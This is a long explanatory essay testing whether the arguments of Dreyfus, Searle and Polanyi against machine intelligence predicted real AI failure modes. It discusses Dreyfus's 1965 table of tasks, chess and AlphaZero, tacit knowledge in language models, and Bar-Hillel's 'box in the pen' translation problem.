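# Did in-principle arguments against machine intelligence predict real failure modes?

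## The three arguments and how to test them as predictions

Arguments that machines cannot be intelligent are older than computers. An in-principle argument holds that some kind of machine can never do a certain thing, however much engineers improve it. This is a stronger claim than a complaint about existing machines, whose faults a better machine might not have. From the 1960s on, philosophers and some computer scientists made in-principle arguments against artificial intelligence (AI). The three most influential are that machines lack the unwritten know-how people rely on, that they lack a body, and that they handle symbols without understanding what the symbols mean. Machines have since done a great deal that these arguments seemed to rule out, but some of their failure modes (recurring, describable kinds of error) look much like what the critics described. Whether the critics foresaw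 these errors or the likeness appears only in hindsight depends on what each critic claimed, and about which machines.

All three arguments go back to a passage in René Descartes's *Discourse on the method* (1637). Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied human actions as closely as practically possible, and he offered two ways of telling them from real people. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in the right spot, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Second, a machine might do many things as well as a person, or better, but it would fail at others, because "reason is an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. No machine, he thought, could hold enough arrangements for everything that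 happens in life. He also didn't take excellence at one task as evidence of a mind, since a clock keeps time more exactly than any person can and has no mind.

Descartes concluded that reason needs an immaterial soul. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found the argument interesting but out of date. He thought it was plausible only for a machine with few possible states, whereas a modern computer has so many that it could, at least in principle, respond to a seemingly unlimited range of situations. Dreyfus still suspected that machines lack something people have, but he proposed that it might be a body that moves itself and is involved in the world.

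### Know-how, bodies and symbols

Tacit know-how is skill or background understanding that people use without being able to state it as rules. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist keeps upright without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description they can give would fit millions of others. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but cannot use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but gave the wrong answer when asked which ones they were.

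Polanyi thought the details of a skill could be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved. But he argued that a skilled person never needed to have them spelled out, and that a learner who masters the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) applied a related idea to computers. He argued that much intelligent behaviour rests on an understanding that people cannot make fully explicit, while a digital computer can use only explicit, unambiguous data and rules. He concluded that a digital computer cannot match people wherever that understanding matters, as it does in everyday language and in recognising varied or distorted patterns. He drew up a table of tasks to show where he thought the limits lay.

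The argument from embodiment is that some tasks require a body that senses and acts, and whose needs and abilities shape what its owner notices. Dreyfus drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom a perceived thing always stands out from a background that stays partly vague. How the parts look depends on the whole. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. A person who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes, for a moment, neither. Dreyfus argued that recognising objects and understanding speech depend on loose expectations about the whole situation, which require a body that can move and handle things. A programmed computer, "even one on wheels which can operate manipulators", has no such body, so he concluded that these tasks are beyond it. In 1965 he mentioned this argument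 only in a footnote and declined to defend it, but he published a defence in 1967.

John Searle, another American philosopher, published the argument from symbols in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) reduced it to three premises. The first is that computer programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols without reference to any meaning. The second is that human minds have contents, meaning that their thoughts are about things. The third is that having the symbols is not enough for having the contents. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind. To support the third premise, he described the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The man lacks something close to what researchers now call grounding,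 the connection between a word or symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often assume. He accepted that computers can think, because brains think and are computers in a trivial sense. He also did not claim that only living tissue can think.

### Rules that people write and weights that a machine learns

Dreyfus was writing about symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. A symbolic program reasons by applying rules written by people to explicit symbols. One of the first was the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, which searched for proofs in elementary logic by trying permitted steps, using rules of thumb to keep the search short. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Newell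 and Simon later proposed that being a physical system that handles symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Another program of the period, STUDENT, solved algebra problems posed in English. Given the fact that distance equals speed times time, it could immediately tackle problems about journeys. However, the user had to call each quantity by exactly the same phrase throughout a problem.

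A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted using examples. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. To train a network to recognise faces, engineers show it a picture, compare its answer with the right one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a very large collection of pictures, without ever defining facial features such as noses for the network. Frank Rosenblatt proposed an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1957, around the time of the Logic Theorist.

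A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Developers now usually train the model further on images, tasks, and people's feedback about its answers.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced the confidence of AI researchers to four assumptions. His 1965 paper had named only one, that thinking breaks down into simple determinate operations. The table compares all four with the newer kind of machine.

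| Assumption | What it holds | Does a system that learns from examples depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in discrete operations, by some equivalent of on/off switches | No. The network can work whether or not neurons do |
| Psychological | The mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules | No. This is a claim about people |
| Epistemological | People can put all knowledge into formal, logical terms | Not in that form. Nobody has to write the knowledge down, though the trained weights are themselves a formal object |
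| Ontological | The world consists of facts, each logically independent of the others | Only in part. The input is still a list of separate numbers, but what the network makes of one number can depend on all the rest |

Dreyfus regarded the biological assumption as a question of fact and thought that neurophysiology had already refuted it. Few AI researchers still held it by then. He also attacked the other three assumptions on philosophical grounds. But he described all four as hypotheses to be judged by the success of the research, so it is fair to test them against later research.

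### What happens when the machine changes

The argument that most clearly illustrates how much depends on the type of machine was a mathematical proof. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both leading figures in symbolic AI, showed that a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot compute certain simple functions, such as "exclusive or", where the right answer is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each input x is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the perceptron answers yes when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t.

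- With both inputs off the sum is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0.
- With either input on alone the answer must be yes, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t. So the unit also answers yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

Training cannot overcome this limit, but adding a second layer can. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit fires when the first unit fires and the second does not. The proof is still sound, but it does not apply to the many-layered networks in use today.

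The argument from tacit know-how is vulnerable in the same way, because it assumes that a computer can use only what people have made explicit for it. If a network can learn to recognise faces from labelled pictures, nobody has to state how to do it. Polanyi himself held that people acquire such knowledge in roughly this way, by practising on cases under a teacher's guidance.

Dreyfus's defenders can answer that he left room for such a machine, though it is a problem for them that today's neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. According to the summary of the 1965 paper, any analysis of intelligent behaviour in the language of digital computers leaves out forms of information processing that people rely on, and progress on the harder tasks must await "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype is the human brain. Neural networks are inspired by the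 brain, and Chauvet recounts that in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart defended the neural networks of the day against the symbolic school. Modern AI would then be a success for his side. Dreyfus did concede in the 1965 paper that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical information-processing system, including the brain, but he set the possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long.

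He also argued that an appeal to learning cannot avoid the problem of language, because learning a language already takes the abilities that computers lack. He took his example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown" to a child who has no language yet, the child cannot know whether the word names the colour, the size, the shape or the kind of object. The child works this out by sharing some of the teacher's goals and interests. Language models learned to use "brown" correctly from a mass of text, without taking part in anyone's daily life. This part of his argument therefore applies to language models, and it was wrong as a claim about the ability to use language.

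The argument from embodiment carries over more easily, since a model that has learned only from text has no more of a body than the Logic Theorist had. Searle insisted that his argument applies to neural networks too. A single processor can compute step by step whatever a network computes in parallel, so a man with a rule book could do the network's work and still understand nothing. Searle's argument therefore applies more widely than the other two, but it gives no reason to expect a wrong answer, because his thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

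### Five tests of a successful prediction

Before AI had its name, people already disputed whether experiments could decide such questions. In October 1949 Polanyi, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman and several others debated mind and machine at the University of Manchester. Blum (2010) published the documents in *Michael Polanyi*. Polanyi started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that formal systems of arithmetic contain statements they cannot decide, and inferred that the mind has a power of reflection that no one can formalise and no machine can have. According to the notes of the meeting, which appeared as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* under the names of Turing and others, Newman replied that Gödel's examples follow a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. Newman thought that logic could not settle the matter and that people would have to work on it experimentally.

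Dreyfus made a similar demand of his opponents in 1965, complaining that AI researchers refused to count any setback as evidence against them. The same standard applies to him, because an argument predicts nothing if every machine error confirms it and no machine success counts against it. Five tests put this standard into practice.

An argument passes the timing test if its author stated the prediction before anyone had seen the failure. The older arguments easily pass for errors of the 2020s, so the test mostly guards against generous rereading. Dreyfus wrote enough that someone who already knows the errors can find a sentence to fit many of them. Criticism also tends to coincide with disappointment. Chauvet describes a cycle of about thirty years, beginning in 1958, in which dramatic successes give way to philosophical critique and unexpected difficulties. A critic who keeps repeating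 the same message will therefore seem to have predicted the difficulties once in every cycle.

To pass the specificity test, an argument must name a kind of task or a kind of error. Descartes made one claim that fails this test and one that passes. The first, that a machine will fail at something or other, has lasted nearly four centuries because every machine so far has failed somewhere. The second was that no machine could give a fitting reply to whatever is said to it, as even the dullest person can. This claim has the better form for a prediction because it names a task and a standard, but it turned out false, since language models meet that standard.

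The reason test requires the failure to occur for the reason given, which is harder to check because the same error can have several causes. A robot may drop a cup because it lacks a bodily sense of how to hold things or because its motors respond too slowly, and the result looks the same either way. The reason can also be sound even though the failure does not last. Dreyfus doubted that anyone would get much further with machines that type from dictation, because listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. He was right about listeners, but dictation software works anyway, partly because it uses the likely wording to choose between sounds.

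The rival test concerns people who reject the argument. If they would have expected the same failure with the same confidence, the failure cannot favour either side. Simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Write the odds on the argument against its rival as a ratio; after a failure, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × (probability of the failure if the argument is right ÷ probability of the failure if the rival is right).

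Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.9 if the argument is right and 0.6 if its rival is right. Observing the failure then multiplies the odds in favor of the argument by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began at 50% moves to 60%, which is weak support. If the probability under the rival is only 0.1, the factor is 9, and the same person moves to 90%. The factors for several failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Five independent failures at 1.5 each give a factor of about 7.6, but five with the same cause are little more evidence than one.

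Successes also change the odds on the argument, and they can change them more than failures do. With the figures 0.9 and 0.6 for failure, the probabilities of success are 0.1 and 0.4, so one success cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value. That more than cancels three failures, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. A strict in-principle argument puts the probability of failure at 1 rather than 0.9, so a single genuine success refutes it.

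Dreyfus quoted a rival prediction, Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He also quoted Simon's admission that a flexible artificial nervous system would be feasible long before comparably flexible senses, hands or legs. Simon therefore also expected clever programs and clumsy robots, at least for a while, so that pattern alone does little to decide between the two men.

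The last test is persistence. If the argument is right, the failure should persist under changes that the argument treats as irrelevant, such as more data or computing, and shrink under relevant ones, such as adding sight or a body. Suppose a model trained only on text gets 40% of questions about handling objects wrong. If training on ten times as much text cuts the error rate to 5%, that is evidence against the argument from embodiment. If the rate stays at 40% with more text but falls to 5% once the model also learns from a camera and a robot arm, that is evidence for the argument. If both changes lower the rate, the test is inconclusive.

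The relevant changes differ between the arguments. For tacit know-how, the change is from written rules to learning from examples. For embodiment, it is the addition of senses and a body to act with, although Dreyfus's remark about wheels and manipulators suggests that he did not expect added hardware to be enough. For Searle, neither change helps. He considered the reply that cameras and limbs would give a program's symbols their meaning, and rejected it. Testing is also difficult because a new model often has more data, more computing power and more kinds of input than the one before it, so it is rarely clear which change reduced its errors. Experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed are much more useful here than comparisons between successive models.

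## Dreyfus's 1965 table of what computers could and could not do

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* after spending the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation. Near the end of the paper, he divided intelligent activities into four areas, listed examples of each in a table, and stated how far digital computers could get with them. He wanted the classification to explain past successes and to "predict what further progress can be expected". Critics of AI have rarely made such definite predictions, and six decades later we can judge most of his entries right or wrong.

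### Three human abilities

Dreyfus noticed that early programs for games, problem solving and translation did well on easy cases and then stopped improving. He thought that people handle the harder cases with three abilities, and that programs use searching and sorting instead.

Dreyfus called one of these abilities fringe consciousness, borrowing from the psychologist William James. His main example was a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then works through possible moves and replies, which he called "counting out". He argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking each piece and its possible defenders, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. He thought that cues from all over the board stay at the edge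 of the player's awareness and make one part of it look promising or dangerous. Someone who notices a ticking clock only when it stops was aware of the ticking in a similar way.

Another ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver tackled logic problems by reducing the difference between a starting formula and a goal, one step at a time. To help it plan, the researchers sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones, which change a formula a lot, and four inessential ones, such as swapping the order of two terms. Dreyfus objected that the researchers had done the insightful part themselves before the program started. A program that did its own sorting would need another program to determine which differences matter, and so on without end.

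Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up close" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The phrase is still imprecise in context, but precise enough to get the result the speaker wants. Dreyfus believed that a computer has to remove every ambiguity. Because each word's meaning depends on the words around it, the computer would need to know what the others meant before it could work out the meaning of any one. He thought that recognising a face or an artistic style takes all three abilities at once.

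### The four areas

Associationistic activities are those in which meaning and context make no difference, such as learning nonsense syllables or playing the game of naming a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one. Non-formal activities include most of everyday life, where people pick up what to do without exact rules. Dreyfus's table lists "None" as the suitable kind of program for these. Simple formal activities have exact rules and few enough possibilities to calculate. Complex formal activities also have exact rules, but too many possibilities to go through. Dreyfus accepted that simple and complex systems differ only in degree, but held that in practice this amounts to a difference in kind.

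| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Naming games, word-by-word translation, mazes by trial and error | Programmable | Correct |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | No program possible | Wrong about translation and distorted patterns |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Programmable | Correct |
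| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Amenable "to only a small extent" | Wrong about all three |

The associationistic and simple formal entries were hardly forecasts, because programs for many of them existed by 1965. The other two areas are the real test of Dreyfus's predictions.

Dreyfus considered translation the clearest failure. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its neural network translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then found that judges preferred human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. So context was the hard part, as Dreyfus had said.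 However, today's language models take in whole documents and translate between widely spoken languages well enough for most everyday purposes and many professional ones.

Computers' ability to recognize distorted patterns has had an unusually direct test. From about 2000, many websites kept out automated programs by asking visitors to read warped letters, on the assumption that only people could. In 2014 Google reported that one of its networks read the hardest of these puzzles with 99.8% accuracy.

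Networks learned to do this much as Dreyfus thought people did. He wrote in the table that people learn non-formal activities from "perspicuous examples", and networks learn from examples too, though they need far more of them. He had seen an early version of the method in a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, which generated and evaluated its own features for telling letters apart. Dreyfus admitted that it had solved part of the problem, but it recognised only five letters, and he dismissed it along with the rest as rigid enumeration.

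### What Dreyfus said about chess

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus responded that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games, and had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess.

The press came to exaggerate these remarks. Martin and Williams (2025) traced them through decades of press reports in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* and found that by 1997 *Newsweek* was claiming Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, when he had only reported the result of one game.

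In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert arranged the game and recounted it with obvious enjoyment in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A computing newsletter printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's own line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the line was a statement of fact about existing programs, not a prediction. Papert asked whether he would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

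The dispute came up again thirty years later, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said on live television that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had said from the beginning that chess is a formal game a computer could in principle play at world-champion level.

The 1965 paper supports Dreyfus on the principle. He wrote that a computer can in principle always solve a problem whose data and rules are explicit, and that the huge number of possible moves in chess is "only a practical objection". But he also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", and that refining a program's rules for judging positions would eventually reach a limit of principle. He expected no significant progress in complex formal activities until someone built a different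 kind of computer. This view was wrong, even though Dennett misstated it.

Dreyfus's critics and defenders both tend to forget that he made one good prediction about chess. He wrote that a player who zeroed in on an interesting area and then left a machine to count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent. In the 2000s, teams of people and programs outplayed strong grandmasters and strong programs working alone.

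### The option that Dreyfus left out

In the table, Dreyfus called chess an "uncomputable" game. Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons as an argument by elimination. A program might play chess well by searching every possible continuation, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by following rules of thumb that people have written down. If none of these works, chess is not computable in practice.

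Checking every possible game of chess is hopeless. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ games. A machine that checked a trillion every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years.

Nim is an example of a game that a computer can play with a shortcut instead of looking ahead. Two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. In 1951 a computer called Nimrod played nim this way at the Festival of Britain. It wrote the size of each row in binary and followed the rule of leaving an even number of 1s in every column.

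- In binary these are 011, 100 and 101. The left and right columns each contain two 1s, but the middle column contains only one.
- Taking two matches from the row of three leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101. Every column now has an even number of 1s.
- Whatever the opponent does changes exactly one row, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again, and so eventually takes the last match.

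Nobody has found a rule like this for chess. Dreyfus gave no general argument that none exists, and Papert pointed out that whether one exists was an open mathematical question that no philosopher could settle in advance.

That leaves rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. Shannon had already noted that such rules hold only when other things are equal. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that novices follow explicit rules, while experts have learned from thousands of hours of play to see what to do in a position, including when to break the rules. Programmers cannot write this skill into a program if experts cannot put it into words.

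According to Martin and Williams, the elimination fails because it leaves out the option of using records of what experts did. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by grandmasters, a collection its engineers called the extended book. When a position matched one in the collection, the program looked up which moves grandmasters had chosen there, how often, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. It combined these facts into a bonus for each move. If the evidence for one move was strong enough, the program played it without searching. The grandmasters did not have to explain their choices. Martin and Williams see the extended book as a forerunner of language models, which also draw on a large record of skilled human behaviour.

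Their point is good, but they may give Deep Blue's opening book too much credit. The book helped only while a game followed moves that somebody had played before. After that, Deep Blue relied on examining about 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules that its engineers had written and tuned. Written rules of thumb were therefore good enough to beat the world champion, provided that the machine applied them fast enough. Dreyfus had conceded in 1965 that only experiment could show how far faster machines and better heuristics would go, though he guessed that the limit was near.

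AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not need records of human play either. It started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The program played against itself, using the network to guide its search. After each batch of games, training adjusted the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured, and the estimates closer to the actual results. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The same method mastered go, in which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Amateurs have since used very odd play to beat strong go programs, but ordinary expert play no longer works against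 them.

AlphaZero chooses moves much as Dreyfus said human players do. Its network picks out the moves that deserve attention, and its search works out what follows from them. The likeness is only partial, because AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, which is far fewer than Stockfish's roughly 60 million but still vastly more than the hundred or fewer a person considers. Dreyfus was right that strong play with little search depends on a sense of where to look, but wrong to think that a digital computer could not acquire one.

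### Theorems in undecidable mathematics

Some branches of mathematics have a mechanical procedure that settles every statement in them. Logicians proved in the 1930s that others, including the arithmetic of whole numbers, have none. A statement in one of these branches may still have a proof, but no procedure can tell in every case whether it does. Dreyfus said that proving such theorems required "intuition and calculation", and he expected computers to supply only the calculation.

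Dreyfus had good reason to mock the optimists of his day. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, claimed that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1963.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how well-known open problems in mathematics have now been solved with the help of AI. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found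 with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a known estimate.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

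By Alpöge's own account, his work with Claude did not divide neatly into human intuition and machine calculation, the kind of partnership that Dreyfus recommended and that his defenders might see here. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge led the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, but he says that a crucial suggestion late in the proof came from Claude. People contributed much less to the hundreds of results that OpenAI released at once in October. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to *Quanta Magazine* coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People chose the problems but did not steer the search for the proofs.

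The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), made a similar claim about mathematical insight. Like Polanyi in the Manchester debate, they started from Gödel's theorem. They argued that a person can see the truth of a sentence that a consistent formal system cannot prove, so the human mind cannot be equivalent to such a system or to any computer. The usual objection is that the person must first know that the system is consistent, which people cannot always tell either. The results of 2026 count against the broader idea that finding deep proofs takes an insight no computation can provide, but they do not affect the logical argument, since a proof in Lean is itself a derivation in a formal system.

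### Papert's reply

Papert wrote his 1968 memo as a polemic, and much of it attacks Dreyfus's competence, but several of its objections have lasted better than its insults.

Dreyfus put checkers in a different class from chess, calling it simple formal partly because, he wrote, a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert noted that a typical position allows about 7 legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Even with only 5 moves at each turn, he calculated, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. At a microsecond each, choosing a single move would take three years. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Dreyfus admired, played well without any such search. Papert concluded that the two games differ in quantity, and that Dreyfus had no basis for separating them.

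Papert also accused Dreyfus of holding machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had used the example of betting on horses to argue that a machine which ignores some possibly relevant facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that the same is true of every intelligent person.

Papert's third complaint was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a program as evidence that no such program could exist. For example, Dreyfus argued that a computer would be caught in a circle because it must settle every word before it can settle any. By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other, but they have the solution x = 100 and y = 1. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would register the lines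 as equal. Papert reported that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people.

Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from those of the 1950s and early 1960s, which had very little capacity. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and Deep Blue later did so at chess.

Dreyfus's forecast passes the timing test, and it passes the specificity test better than most because he named the tasks. Simon's rival forecast of a computer chess champion by the end of 1967 failed, which made Dreyfus look right. But Papert also expected small machines with little knowledge to play badly, so the failures of the 1960s do not favour Dreyfus over Papert. Dreyfus does fairly well on the reason test for symbolic AI, because people did find it very hard to write down what experts know. His table fails the persistence test, because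 digital computers later overcame the failures through faster hardware and learning from examples.

Papert also misjudged how AI would develop. He thought that intelligence would come from large amounts of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He thought researchers who hoped to get it from randomly connected, self-organising machines were romantics, and as extreme as Dreyfus. Modern neural networks begin with random weights and organise themselves through training, so they draw more on the romantics' ideas than Papert would have expected.

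### Is a neural network a different sort of computer?

The best defence of the table is that Dreyfus made an exception for "computers of an entirely different sort". He indicated what he meant by quoting Shannon, who had wondered about a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components do not perform simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network well. People can seldom say what a single weight means, and a trained network responds to similar inputs in similar ways without a written definition of similarity.

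But Dreyfus added that such machines "could not be digital computers", and AlphaZero and Claude run on digital chips. His defenders can answer that the network is a different machine from the chip that simulates it. Dreyfus himself distinguished between an analogue device and a digital computer that solves the equations describing it. He wrote that the computer processes information about the device's physics, which is different from the information the device processes.

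But that answer supports only Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI, not his forecast about digital computers. If a digital computer can simulate a machine of the different sort quickly enough to be useful, then digital computers can do the tasks in the table. Dreyfus thought such a simulation was impossible in practice, partly because nobody knew the equations describing the brain. Nobody knows them now either, but neural networks did not need them, because training finds weights that work without copying any particular brain.

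Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, argued that hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, was coming closer to disproving Dreyfus. Their claim was too cautious for chess, go and the recognition of distorted patterns, where computers had already proved him wrong by 2024. The mathematical results have since settled another entry in his table.

### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

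If a language model has tacit knowledge, Dreyfus was wrong to assume that a computer can use only what somebody has made explicit. Whether a model has it depends on what tacit knowledge is. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a precise definition in 1990 with neural networks in mind, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

Davies's definition lies between two simpler ideas. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit the rule, whatever goes on inside. Tacit knowledge requires more than conformity but less than a stored statement. Davies set three conditions:

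- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do.
- **Causal systematicity:** one internal mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same piece of knowledge. A system that had memorised each question and answer separately would fail this condition.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs about the same thing must share a physical feature that sets off the common mechanism.

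Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could meet the last condition. Such a network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single feature. Budding replies that the definition doesn't require an identical feature. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to lead related inputs to the same mechanism.

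She cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model, as evidence of a common mechanism. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer answered a factual prompt correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain layers in the middle of the network mattered most. The researchers then changed the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After edits of this kind, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed its answers to the reworded prompts.

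Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to reworded prompts, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method locates the mechanism.

Davies's definition also differs from what Polanyi and Dreyfus had in mind. Davies was looking for rules that a system follows without storing them as statements, whereas Dreyfus denied that expert skill consists of rules at all. The location of the Eiffel Tower is a poor example of Polanyi's kind of knowledge, since anyone who knows it can say it. AlphaZero's judgement of a chess position is a better example, because the program acquired it through practice, no programmer wrote it down, and it is not available as rules that a person could learn and follow.

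## Everyday knowledge: Bar-Hillel's pen, Cyc and the Winograd schemas

Most knowledge that people leave unstated is far more ordinary than a grandmaster's feel for a chess position. It includes knowing which objects fit inside which others. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had given up on fully automatic translation, argued in 1960 that a translating machine would need this knowledge and that nobody could supply it. Douglas Lenat later spent forty years trying to supply it by hand through the Cyc project, and other researchers designed the Winograd schemas to test whether a machine had it.

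### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finds it there. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to choose between them if the target language has a separate word for each. English speakers choose the playpen automatically. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

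The usual answer at the time was to look at the neighbouring words. Warren Weaver, whose memorandum of 1949 did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that anyone who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can tell what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, because they know things that the text leaves out. Their reasoning, if they had to spell it out, would go roughly like this:

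- A toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
- A thing fits inside another only if it is smaller.
- The story describes ordinary life and is not a dream or a fairy tale.
- So the pen is a playpen.

Neighbouring words can also mislead a program. If it interpreted "pen" as a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby, it would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, although the two sentences contain the same words.

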